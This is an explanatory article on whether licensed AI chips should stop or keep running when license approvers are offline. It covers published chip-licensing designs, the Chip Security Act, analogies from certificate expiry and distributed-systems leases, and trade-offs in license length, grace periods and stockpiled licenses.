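# Should licensed AI chips stop or keep running when approvers are unavailable?

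## What licensed AI chips are and what a lapse means

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. A licensed AI chip would work only while it held a current license, which is a digitally signed message that lets that particular chip run for a set time or a set amount of work. Researchers and policy institutes have proposed several designs, mainly to enforce export controls or a future international agreement on AI. The owner would keep the chip, but a regulator, a manufacturer or a group of states would decide periodically whether it could keep running.

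If a chip's license expires while the people who sign new ones are offline, incapacitated or in dispute, the chip must either stop or keep running, and its designers have to choose which before they ship it. No government is publicly known to run such a system, so the evidence on how to choose comes from published designs, calculations and comparable systems in other fields.

The word "license" has an older use in this area, in "export license", which is a legal permit to ship goods abroad. An export license has no effect on the goods themselves, so chips shipped under one will run for as long as the hardware lasts.

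### Signatures, approvers and quorums

Digital signatures prevent a chip's owner from forging a license. They rely on a pair of mathematically related numbers, called keys. The approver, a party whose signature counts toward issuing a license, keeps the private key secret, and the manufacturer stores the matching public key in the chip. To issue a license, the approver writes a message such as "chip 4021 may run for 30 days" and uses the private key to compute a signature, a string of digits that fits only that message. The chip uses the public key to check that the signature matches the message. Changing 30 to 300 breaks the match, and in a sound scheme, a forger who reads the public key out of the chip has no practical way to work out the private key.

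None of this needs a network connection. An owner could carry a license into a data center on a memory stick, which is why much of the literature calls the arrangement "offline licensing". The chip could stay on an isolated network permanently, but the approvers still have to be at work often enough to sign the next license.

A single approver makes every licensing decision alone. When several parties share the decision, they usually use a k-of-n quorum, which requires at least k of the n approvers to sign. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three approvers can still issue licenses if the other two are unreachable. If a third becomes unreachable, licensing stops for everyone, even if the remaining two are willing to sign. A higher k makes it harder for a few parties to approve something dangerous, but easier for a few to halt all licensing, and under a 5-of-5 rule one absent approver is enough to halt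 it.

A lapse is the moment a chip's license expires, or its allowance of work runs out, with no valid successor. Suppose a data center's licenses last 30 days and the operator applies for new ones on day 20. If the new licenses arrive by day 30, work continues without interruption. If they don't, the old ones lapse. A valid signature proves that the approvers agreed, but the chips cannot tell why one is missing. The regulator may have refused, its signing computer may have broken down, or two governments may be withholding their signatures over an unrelated dispute.

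If a chip stopped only when it received a signed refusal from the approvers, an owner who expected a refusal could keep the chip running by not delivering it, because the owner controls what reaches the chip. If the license expires by default, the owner needs a message from the approvers to keep the chip running, and so has a reason to deliver it. The drawback is that the chip cannot distinguish a refusal from silence.

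### Fail-closed, fail-open and "fail-safe"

When its license lapses, a fail-closed chip stops or loses most of its function, while a fail-open chip keeps running. The terms don't imply that either behavior is wise. They can confuse readers who know some electronics, because current flows through a closed switch and stops at an open one. "Closed" and "open" here have the same sense as for a gate, which blocks passage when closed.

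The more familiar term "fail-safe" is worse because it doesn't specify who is safe. If a fire door's electric lock releases in a power cut, the people inside can get out, but a burglar can also get in. Locksmiths call this kind of lock "fail-safe" and one that stays locked without power "fail-secure".

In computer security, "fail-safe" has the opposite meaning from the one locksmiths use. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) defines "fail-safe defaults" as the rule that a system should deny access unless something explicitly permits it. Under this definition, a fail-safe chip would stop when its license lapses, whereas under the locksmith's definition it would keep running.

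They argue for the rule on the grounds that designers make mistakes. If a system lists who may enter, a mistake tends to shut out someone who has a right to be there, and that person complains until an administrator corrects the list. If the system instead lists who may not enter, a mistake tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed for years in ordinary use. The argument applies quite well to chips. An operator whose chips stop will call within minutes, but one whose chips keep running without a license has no reason to mention it.

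The assumption that a wrongful refusal does little harm, and that someone is available to correct it, carries over less well to AI chips. One user who cannot open a file loses an afternoon, but a lapse could stop every chip in a data center at once, and the people who could correct it are the approvers whose absence caused it. Whether stopping is safe also depends on what the chips are doing. Stopping them is good if they were training a dangerous model without permission but harmful if they were running software that a hospital relies on, and a chip may be unable to distinguish the two.

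### The proposals

Chips attract this sort of proposal because they are physical, few and hard to make. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while a chip can be in only one place. They add that a handful of companies dominate the supply chain, and that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule aimed at those chips would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

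In January 2024, two American policy institutes published proposals, one of which was *Secure, Governable Chips* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The CNAS design would put a hardened "security module" in every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, was valid and up to date. It would also check the chip's operating license where the rules required one, and the manufacturer or a regulator would renew that license periodically. If either check failed, the module would block the chip, which makes the design fail-closed. CNAS had in mind owners who had acquired chips in breach of an export agreement or who refused to take part in a legally required verification.

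CNAS likened the license to the product keys that unlock commercial software and noted that some businesses already use hardware licenses of this kind. It acknowledged that commercial versions do not normally have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical effort to build adequate protection. Firms that started on the day of publication would have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028. CNAS suggested that firmware updates could meanwhile add an early version of the license to exported chips, as an extra precaution in places with a high risk of smuggling.

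The other institute was RAND. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by RAND's Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, described offline licensing as a feature that might let companies export chips that the controls would otherwise block. The researcher James Petrie then worked on how to build it. Petrie's 2024 design would add licensing to existing chips through a firmware update, and a further 2025 design would put the license check into circuits spread across each new chip.

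Not everyone regards licensing as the next step. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp and Petrie, see it as a tool for later, when the risks of AI development warrant it, or for dealings with less trusted parties. Their report, which grew out of an August 2024 workshop, argues for starting research early because changes to chips take years to reach production. Early research would give governments a tool that is ready to use, and they could still decide not to use it.

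The flexHEG reports of 2025, by Petrie and others, generalized the idea. A flexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposed tamper-protected processor that checks and enforces rules on an AI chip. A simple license controls only whether the chip may run, but a flexHEG could also enforce conditions on what it runs, and several states could control those conditions jointly. After a lapse, the chip could then fall back to a baseline ruleset, a short list of permitted uses, instead of either continuing in full operation or stopping completely.

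### Where things stand in December 2026

The AI chips now on sale don't need a regulator's approval to run. The US legislation closest to such a requirement is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill concerned with where exported chips are.

The bill might have gone further. Shortly before its introduction in May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, wanted rules to track chips after sale and to prevent them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. Chips under the second rule would have been close to the licensed chips in the proposals above.

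On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to send the bill that Foster later cosponsored to the full House, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* page gives the vote as 42 to 0. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) offered a later text, dated June 28, as an addition to the annual defense bill. This version would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted them. On-site audits would qualify, as would attestations by a trusted company or signals that a chip exchanges with a server at a known location. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

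This text does not require the government to disable chips. A rule of construction near the end states that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch is a built-in means of disabling a chip, and geofencing confines a chip's use to an area. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has publicly opposed kill switches. The clause does not bar the Secretary from requiring them, however. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a draft that prohibited features able to disable chips without due process, but the June text contains no such prohibition.

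The bill also requires the Secretary to assess possible enhancements within two years of enactment, including methods to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips, and allows the Secretary to then require those that seem appropriate. A Secretary who wanted operating licenses could cite that passage. Opponents could reply that the section is mainly about verification, and that Congress would have said so plainly if it had meant to authorize a shutdown. The wording does not settle which reading is right. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the first assessment would be due at the end of 2028, so any such dispute is some way off.

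The June text covers a situation similar to a lapse, in which a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be. The final rule may require a report to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, after a reasonable time for someone to verify or repair the mechanism. The text does not require the chip to stop automatically, so this arrangement is fail-open with a grace period.

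The bill was still being negotiated in mid-November. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators might fold into the defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who criticizes the bill's long deadlines, expected the final text in December.

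Lawmakers and industry have argued mostly about whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so the account rests on Foster's word. The bill's most demanding option would have a chip signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). With further engineering, a chip that must send a signal at startup could also wait for permission before starting, though the June text does not require this.

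On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government export audits. Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 and presents it as a defense against smuggling and diversion. It now covers more than 100,000 data center chips. A neocloud that does not meet the requirement may have to answer to Nvidia or an auditor, but its chips do not need a signed message from either to run.

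## How a chip enforces expiry

To enforce expiry, a chip must track how much of its license is left and be able to stop when none remains. Three published designs do this differently, which affects how long a chip could keep working while its approvers were offline.

### A meter in the firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest design. A firmware update would add it to both new chips and chips already sold. A regulator signs each license, a small file that contains one chip's identity number, a serial number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step, and a modern AI chip goes through more than a billion of them per second.

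When the chip starts up, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware. The firmware then searches the memory that keeps its contents without power for an unused license. The license must be for this chip, and the license's serial number must be higher than that of any license the chip has used before, so that nobody can use the same license twice. The license's allowance must be plausible (a negative number would fail), and its signature must match the regulator's public key. That key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature also protects it from being replaced.

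If the firmware finds no valid license, the chip reports an error and does not compute. If the firmware finds one, it records the license's serial number as used, adds the license's allowance to a meter and lets the chip work normally. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for a valid license again.

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 gigahertz (1.7 billion cycles per second), a reasonable assumption for a data center chip, the license lasts 10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days of use. At 1.2 gigahertz it would last about 9.6 days. Identical licenses loaded on two chips at the same time can therefore expire days apart, and an operator can't predict the expiry date without predicting both the clock rate and the hours of use.

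Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can already count them and they track running time closely. Finer measures of work would matter only if the license had to distinguish between kinds of computing, but this license only turns the chip on or off.

A chip must store its record of used serial numbers in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests using the one-time fuses that already store a chip's minimum firmware version, but estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. Running a chip continuously for five years on 6.8-day licenses would take about 268 licenses, even without restarts. If each license used up one bit, many chips would run out of fuses before they wore out. Issuing larger licenses less often would solve this, so the choice of validity period may depend partly on how much spare memory a chip has.

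Petrie acknowledges that without hardware changes, the design remains open to physical attack. An attacker might still struggle to repeat the work reliably on thousands of chips. In one proposed defense, the chip would compare several readings of its own usage and discard the rest of its license if they disagreed. A faulty sensor could presumably trigger the same response, and an honest operator's license would then lapse even though the approvers had done their part.

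### Locks spread across the chip

If the license is checked only once, in firmware, an attacker has only one check to defeat. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of "security blocks" into each new chip. These are small hardware circuits that each enforce the license independently. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in a chip like Nvidia's H100.

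To renew a license, each block generates a 128-bit random number as a challenge. The chip collects the challenges from its blocks, and the owner passes them to the approver. For each challenge, the approver signs a reply that works only for that challenge. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to its usage allowance. The block subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it lets through.

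At zero, the block stops performing a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as controlling a switch that routes data or a circuit that adds numbers. Calculations go wrong if even a few blocks stop working, so anyone trying to use the chip without a license would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie accepts that flaws in the blocks could also halt licensed operators' work, but expects the testing methods that chipmakers use for other components to keep the risk down.

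The 2025 design replaces the 2024 design's serial-number record with a random challenge. An old reply doesn't fit a new challenge, and Petrie estimates that the chance of a challenge ever matching an earlier one is negligible. The main version of the block therefore needs no permanent memory. However, the approver cannot sign anything until the chip has produced its challenges. A regulator could prepare licenses for the 2024 design weeks ahead and send them on a disk, without needing any data back. The 2025 design requires about 10 kilobytes to leave the chip at each renewal, which Petrie expects to worry operators who isolate their data centers to prevent leaks of secrets.

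The designs also differ in how easily a chip could switch to a new approver. The 2024 design stores the public key in firmware, so the manufacturer could replace it with an update if a regulator lost its signing key or ceased to exist. Petrie prefers a key in the wiring because nobody can misconfigure it after manufacture, but that key is permanent, so a chip built for one set of approvers cannot later switch to another.

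### A deadline and a minimum rule version

A flexHEG enforces rules on what a chip runs, so its approvers have to use licenses both to permit the chip to run and to make sure it uses the current rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider publishing updates and letting owners install them. This would not be enough to enforce the rules, because an owner who disliked a new rule could choose not to install it. It would be enough if the flexHEG only reported how a chip had been working, because each report would show which rules applied at the time.

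One proposal is a periodic license that specifies the oldest rule version a chip may use. The flexHEG halts the chip if too much time has passed since the last license, or if the chip's rules are older than the license allows. An operator with a newly signed license therefore still can't run the chip if the required rule update hasn't arrived. Licenses could reach isolated sites over links that let data in but not out.

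A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes updates that would expire after a limited time, such as three months. The device would then lock down or fall back to a baseline ruleset. The report also considers a softer alternative, in which owners prove which version they are running and face retaliation if they fall behind. But it warns that one state could delay its updates until its rivals had installed theirs, and would then be the only one still able to do what the new rules forbid.

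Petrie and Aarne would measure time with either a secure real-time clock or a cycle counter. A real-time clock gives every chip the same deadline, but it needs its own power supply and protection against resetting. A cycle counter doesn't need to track the date, but it doesn't advance while the chip is idle, so an owner could save up running time. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a check on this.

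### When the power goes out

In the 2025 design, the allowance in every security block is zero when the chip powers on, so a power cut erases the license even if it had 90 days left. To restart the chips, the operator has to send the approvers new challenges and wait for the replies. The chips cannot restart while the approvers are offline.

Petrie plans for a broken connection between chips and approvers. The licenses would last long enough, perhaps days, for someone to restore contact, and in an emergency the messages could go by satellite or on a physical storage device. However, a longer license stops helping if the power goes out, and delivering a storage device is useful only if someone at the other end can sign a new license.

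The 2024 design handles power cuts better because it can store unused licenses in permanent memory, though a partly used license is still lost when the chip powers off. Suppose an operator has five 6.8-day licenses, one in use and four in reserve, when the approvers go offline. Two days later the power fails. The chip loses the 4.8 days remaining on the first license, but when the power returns it loads the second and can run for about 27 more days. A chip of the 2025 design with the same 34 days on its meter would stop at the power cut and would not restart when the power returned.

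This advantage depends on secure permanent memory. As a fallback for chips that lack it, Petrie proposed in 2024 that the chip request approval each time it starts up. An outage then has the same effect as in the later design.

Permanent memory could also make the 2025 design less strict. One variant of the security block replaces the random number with a fixed identity number and a counter. The approvers could in principle work out that block's next challenge and sign a reply in advance, so a chip built entirely from such blocks could restart on stored replies. Petrie introduces the variant because outsiders find it hard to verify that a random number generator is not rigged, and recommends mixing several types of block in each chip. The blocks with random challenges would still prevent a mixed chip from restarting on stored replies.

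A flexHEG could restart and run until its original deadline if it kept its license in permanent memory and its clock had a battery. If the battery failed, the device could no longer determine the date. Its designers would have to decide in advance whether it should then treat the license as expired and stop (fail-closed) or treat it as valid and keep running (fail-open).

Chips lose power for ordinary reasons too, such as maintenance. Petrie and Aarne's method for counting the calculations in a training run begins by switching every AI chip off and on again to clear its memory. If those chips contained the 2025 security blocks, every run counted this way would have to wait for a new round of signatures.

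### Expiry or revocation

Most of these problems would disappear if the chip were fail-open, running until it received a signed order to stop, but its owner could then keep it running by blocking the order. Petrie rejects the idea because an "off" message can't be relied on to reach a chip that is in an unknown location, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. A stolen or smuggled chip, the kind a regulator would most want to stop, may well be in that position. The 2025 paper instead describes each security block as a "deadman's switch", a control that stops a machine, such as a train, when its operator lets go.

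As a compromise, the chip could regularly check whether its license is still valid and keep running if it gets no response. Web browsers checked website certificates this way for years, but their makers have largely abandoned the practice.

### How browsers came to rely on expiry

A website proves its identity with a certificate, which is a statement by a certificate authority (usually a company) that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain. If a thief copies the private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires, but users aren't protected until their browsers receive that information. A browser can download a list of revoked certificates or query the authority through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

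If a browser cannot find out a certificate's status, it has to assume the certificate is either valid or invalid. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* calls assuming it is invalid "hard fail" and assuming it is valid "soft fail". Mozilla aimed for hard fail wherever possible. In practice, some browsers and other programs ignored OCSP queries that timed out. The Linux news site LWN points out that this amounts to giving up on OCSP if an attacker can interfere with the network traffic.

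In a 2012 post on the blog ImperialViolet, Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, compared soft fail to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. An attacker who can intercept a visitor's connection to a website can generally block the revocation check too. Hard fail also had drawbacks. Langley put the median time for a successful check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second, and an outage at the certificate authority would have made working websites unreachable.

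Chrome generally no longer makes online checks and relies on lists that Google sends to browsers, mainly for emergencies, according to Chromium's *CRLSets*. Mozilla moved to storing revocation data in the browser and announced in *CRLite* that Firefox 142 would stop making OCSP queries for domain-validated certificates, which certify only control of a domain. Local lists remove the delay, but the browser still has to receive them. People who want protection from fraudulent websites can reasonably be expected to accept these lists, but the holder of a smuggled chip would not want to receive a list that includes it.

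The industry's other response was to let certificates expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, which sets the rules for certificates, voted to cut their maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47 (*Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). Certificate issuers voted 25 to 0 in favor, with five abstentions, and all four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favor. The ballot argues that revocation services are unreliable, partly because several parties must act before a revocation takes effect, while the enforcement of validity periods is "incredibly reliable". The limit is now 200 days and will fall to 100 on March 15, 2027, and to 47 on March 15, 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*).

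*6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, offers certificates that last 160 hours. That is about 6.7 days, close to the 6.8 days of the example chip license. Because the certificates expire so soon, Let's Encrypt's parent body, ISRG, decided to leave out the addresses that browsers would use to check for revocation.

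This history is good evidence for Petrie's view that a system should not depend on a "stop" message getting through, but weaker evidence that stopping is safe. Most browsers respond to an expired certificate with a warning that the visitor can often click past, whereas a fail-closed chip whose license has expired does no work at all. A website whose certificate authority is offline can also switch to another, and 30 issuers took part in the 2025 vote alone. A licensed chip would have only the approvers whose keys it holds. Even though websites have a choice of issuers, McPherrin says that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make six-day certificates the default, because not every subscriber has automated renewal.

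### Expiry dates that nobody checks

In 2026, Secure Boot certificates expired on Windows computers around the world, and the computers kept starting. Secure Boot makes a computer's firmware check the signatures on startup software before running it. The certificates dated from 2011, and Microsoft (2025) lists their expiry dates as June 24, June 27 and October 19, 2026. Microsoft has been replacing them with certificates issued in 2023, mostly through automatic updates.

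Microsoft told users in advance, in *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), that computers without the replacement certificates would still start and run normally. After the June expiry dates, AlmaLinux (2026), which distributes a version of the Linux operating system, reported that existing systems were starting as before. Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reported the same of computers without the new certificates in late October, when all the old ones had expired.

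Computers with expired Secure Boot certificates keep starting because their firmware ignores the expiry dates. Ubuntu's *Microsoft UEFI CA rotation* explains that software signed with a 2011 certificate will continue to start unless someone explicitly revokes it. Debian, another Linux project, traces this to the Secure Boot specification, which expects firmware to check signatures but not to enforce the dates. CIQ's *No, your Secure Boot certificate is not expiring in June* gives the practical reason that firmware cannot reliably verify the clock while a computer is starting up. The expiry dates do affect Microsoft, which now signs new startup software with the 2023 certificates. A computer without those certificates cannot verify the new software.

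Secure Boot is therefore fail-open, with a penalty that grows over time. An affected computer still receives ordinary Windows updates, but it gets no fixes for its startup software and no additions to its firmware's list of blocked software. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) calls this a "degraded security state" and warns that newer operating systems and hardware may eventually fail to load. Strict enforcement would have stopped many computers on dates fixed 15 years earlier, because Microsoft does not send the new certificates to computers with unsupported versions of Windows.

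The case shows that an expiry date in a signed file has no effect on an AI chip unless the hardware can track time and stops running when the date passes. Both of Petrie's designs avoid the need to track time by counting the chip's own activity, but a flexHEG with a real-time clock would have to track it reliably.

The Secure Boot penalty would also work badly in a licensing system. On a personal computer, the loss of security updates mainly harms the owner, who therefore has a reason to install the new certificates. An AI chip that stopped receiving updates when its license lapsed would keep any flaws discovered later, including flaws in the license check itself, which its owner might welcome. A regulator who chose a fail-open design would do better to keep sending security updates to chips with lapsed licenses.

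## How long a license lasts

Once a chip can enforce an expiry date, its approvers have to decide how far ahead to set it. A license that lasts for months protects the owner if the approvers go offline, but the approvers may also have to wait months to stop a chip they no longer want to run. This is because the chip runs until its license expires, whether the approvers are offline or have refused to renew it.

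### The validity formula

Suppose the approvers renew a chip's license every R days, and each renewal resets the time left to V days. The worst time for the approvers to go offline is just before a renewal, when the chip has V − R days left. The chip therefore keeps running through any outage of up to V − R days, provided a new license arrives as soon as the outage ends.

If the approvers are available but decide to stop renewing, the chip again runs until its license expires. That takes V − R days if they decide just before a renewal is due, and V days if they decide just after a renewal.

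For a seven-day license topped up daily, V = 7 and R = 1. The chip survives any outage of up to six days, and a halt takes effect after six to seven days. A grace interval of G days, during which the chip keeps running after its license expires, adds G days to both the outage limit and the halt delay. With G = 3, the chip survives outages of up to nine days, and a halt takes effect after nine to ten days.

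| License (V) | Renewed every (R) | Grace (G) | Longest outage the chip is sure to survive | Time for a halt to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6 days | none | 1 day | 1 to 7 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | none | 6 days | 6 to 7 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | 3 days | 9 days | 9 to 10 days |
| 30 days | 7 days | none | 23 days | 23 to 30 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | none | 60 days | 60 to 90 days |

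The first two rows show the only easy improvement, which is to renew more often. Renewing a seven-day license daily instead of every six days raises the guaranteed protection from one day to six, while the slowest possible halt still takes seven days. Hourly renewal would add less than another day of protection.

The formula assumes that the chip works constantly and never loses power, and that each renewal tops the license up to V instead of adding V to what is left. The security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design add a set amount with every license, so approvers who wanted a seven-day limit would start with seven days and then add one day at a time. If they added seven days every day, the balance would grow by six days a day and the chip would take longer and longer to halt.

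### Leases in distributed computing

Computer scientists faced a similar choice in the 1980s, in networks where workstations shared files on a central server. Each workstation kept copies of the files it used often, and had to avoid using a copy after the original had changed. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed that the server grant each workstation a lease on a file. During the lease, nobody else could change the file without that workstation's agreement, so the workstation could use its copy without checking the server. If the workstation crashed, anyone who wanted to change the file had to wait for the lease to expire.

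Short leases keep that wait short. They also speed up recovery after a server crash. The server must still honor the leases it granted before the crash, and the simplest way is to block all changes for the length of the longest lease. Long leases need fewer renewals.

In Gray and Cheriton's model of leases, renewal traffic is roughly proportional to 1/(1 + rt), where r is reads per second and t is the lease length in seconds. In the system they measured, r was 0.864, so a ten-second lease cut renewal traffic to 1/(1 + 8.64), or about 10% of what constant checking would need. The server's total load was then within 5% of its load with leases that never expired. A longer lease could cut the load by at most that 5%, and every extra second would lengthen the wait after a crash.

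Renewing chip licenses less often has similar diminishing returns. Moving from daily to weekly renewal saves 313 rounds of signing a year, moving from weekly to monthly saves another 40, and moving from monthly to quarterly saves only eight more. If the validity period grows in step with the renewal interval, that last move also adds about two months to the longest a halt could take.

The comparison is weaker for outages. Gray and Cheriton assume that failures are too rare to affect average performance, and a workstation whose lease has expired can normally request another from the server, whereas a chip can't renew its license while its approvers are offline. The lease model is a good argument against making licenses very long just to reduce the number of renewals, but license designers would still have to add enough time to cover the longest outage they want chips to keep running through.

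Gray and Cheriton also let the server choose a different term for each file, down to zero for files that many people edit. Approvers could similarly give short licenses to clusters large enough to train the most capable models and longer ones to chips that run hospital software. They would need to know which group each chip belonged to, and owners would have a reason to get their chips into the group with longer licenses.

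### Published periods

Published suggestions for license length range from ten minutes to three months. All are designers' proposals rather than results from trials on licensed chips.

The shortest interval comes from a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025), which suggested that governments should be able to update a chip's rules about every ten minutes, so that they could respond to an AI catastrophe as it unfolded. Dalrymple proposed only this update interval, not an expiry period. But an owner could avoid an emergency rule by blocking the update and continuing under the old rules until they expired. Guaranteeing a response within minutes would therefore require rules that expire within minutes, and a short network fault would then be enough to stop the chips. If rules lasted 20 minutes and a new set arrived every ten, the chips would be guaranteed to keep running only through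 interruptions of up to ten minutes.

Licenses in Petrie's 2025 design last for days, which allows time to restore a broken connection. The paper's calculations assume daily licenses for most blocks and monthly ones for an unusual type that uses no cryptography. That type of block shares a 10,000-bit secret with the approver, and each license reveals 50 of those bits. Petrie allows for about 100 licenses over five years, which would reveal at most half of the secret, and an attacker would still need roughly a year of guessing to forge a license. Daily licenses would reveal nearly all of the secret over the same five years, so a chip that depended on these blocks could not have such short licenses.

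*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a three-month license as its main example. It suggests a shorter period, perhaps one month, for the first version of the firmware, because early versions are likely to contain bugs and a shorter period would get fixes to every chip quickly. The period could grow as the firmware became more stable, but might have to shrink again if AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

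The main drawback of a three-month license, as Petrie and Aarne point out, is that owners could ignore a new rule for three months, which is long enough to train a large model. Petrie and Aarne use 10^26 operations as an example of a limit on a single workload. A data center with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second (a plausible rate for an H100), would complete that many in about 29 days. If the approvers decided to stop renewing the day after they issued three-month licenses, the owner could still start a run of that size and finish it with about two months left. With seven-day licenses, the chips would stop about a quarter of the way through the run.

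*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a finite budget of operations, so that a training run above a certain scale could not finish without a renewal. The approvers could then review every large run partway through. They would have to set the budget per chip according to the size of the cluster, because ten times as many chips can do ten times as much work on the same individual budgets.

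### Isolated sites and one-way links

Frequent renewal is hardest on data centers that are cut off from outside networks for security. Their staff can bring in licenses on a physical drive, an option that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions, but daily deliveries are much more work than quarterly ones.

Slow delivery also uses up part of each license. If a license is valid for seven days from signing and takes two days to arrive, the chip can run on it for only five days. When the approvers return from an outage, the new license takes another two days to reach the chip. With daily signing, the longest outage the chip is sure to run through falls from six days to four, but halting the chip still takes six to seven days. An isolated site therefore needs a longer license than a connected one to get the same protection against outages.

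Petrie and Aarne propose data diodes, which are links that carry data only into a site. These would ease the burden because they could deliver a new license every hour without letting the site's secrets out. Dalrymple would use the same kind of link to broadcast signed rules to isolated chips.

Broadcasting works best if one message suits every chip. In the 1989 lease design, the server could periodically send all workstations a single extension for the standard system files, without waiting for requests. When someone wanted to change a file, the server left it out of the next extension and waited for the old lease to expire. Approvers could likewise broadcast a list of licensed chips and stop a chip by omitting its number.

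A diode does not help with Petrie's 2025 security blocks, which must send out challenges before each renewal. If the 10 kilobytes of outgoing data is per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have to release about one gigabyte per renewal, or 90 gigabytes every three months with daily renewals. Security staff could not easily check this data for stolen secrets, because well-encrypted data looks like random numbers. A longer license for these chips therefore reduces the risk of a leak as well as the work of renewal.

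### What a grace interval adds

By the formula, a seven-day license with a three-day grace interval is equivalent to a ten-day license. The chip stops at the same time in both cases but behaves differently during the last three days.

A chip with a ten-day license runs normally until the license expires, then stops. An operator who watches the renewals will notice the first one missed, but a company that rents the chips may not learn of the problem until its work is interrupted. With a three-day grace interval, the chip can report that its license has expired while it is still running, which gives its users time to save their work, move to other computers or press the approvers for an answer. The reports may also help the approvers locate the fault. If they have been signing licenses as usual and chips start to report expired ones, the fault must lie between the signing office and the chips.

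Early renewal can provide some of the same warning. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that parties who voluntarily bind their chips to rules for a fixed time promise to renew well before the old commitment expires. If one party then misses its renewal date, the others learn that it may be about to abandon the rules, and its chips remain bound until the old commitment expires. A missed license renewal could give a similar warning, but only to people who track the renewal schedule.

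A grace interval can also come with conditions. A flexHEG might let a chip finish its current jobs but block new training runs. A simple on-off license cannot distinguish between jobs, so it would need cruder conditions, such as a lower speed.

The conditions of the grace interval need to limit the chip's operation in some way. If the chip runs exactly as before, operators will come to treat day ten as the real expiry date, and the warning will arrive after they have used up their spare time. Strict conditions would discourage this, but they would also affect operators who applied on time and were waiting for offline approvers.

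Grace intervals help most where operators renew at the last minute. A 90-day license renewed every 90 days guarantees no protection against an outage, because one could begin on the day the license expires. A 14-day grace interval would guarantee 14 days of protection and lengthen the slowest halt from 90 days to 104.

### Reserves and stockpiles

An operator can also gain time by keeping spare licenses, as Petrie's 2024 design allows. Each spare adds its full length both to the outage the chip can survive and to the time before a halt takes effect. Four spare seven-day licenses therefore work much like an extra 28 days of validity.

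Approvers can plan for a reserve they know about, but owners could also stockpile licenses that the approvers expected them to use. Suppose a regulator sends a seven-day license every week to a chip that runs only half the time. After a year the chip has used 26 licenses and its owner has 26 left, enough for half a year of continuous running after the regulator stops issuing them. Each license works on only one chip, so the owner could not transfer the spares to a busier one, but could leave some chips idle all year as a reserve fleet.

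Stockpiled licenses make a halt uneven as well as slow. Owners who used their licenses as intended would stop within days, while those who had saved licenses for a halt would keep running their chips, and the regulator might not know who they were. In an agreement between states, the state that expected to break the rules would have the strongest reason to stockpile licenses.

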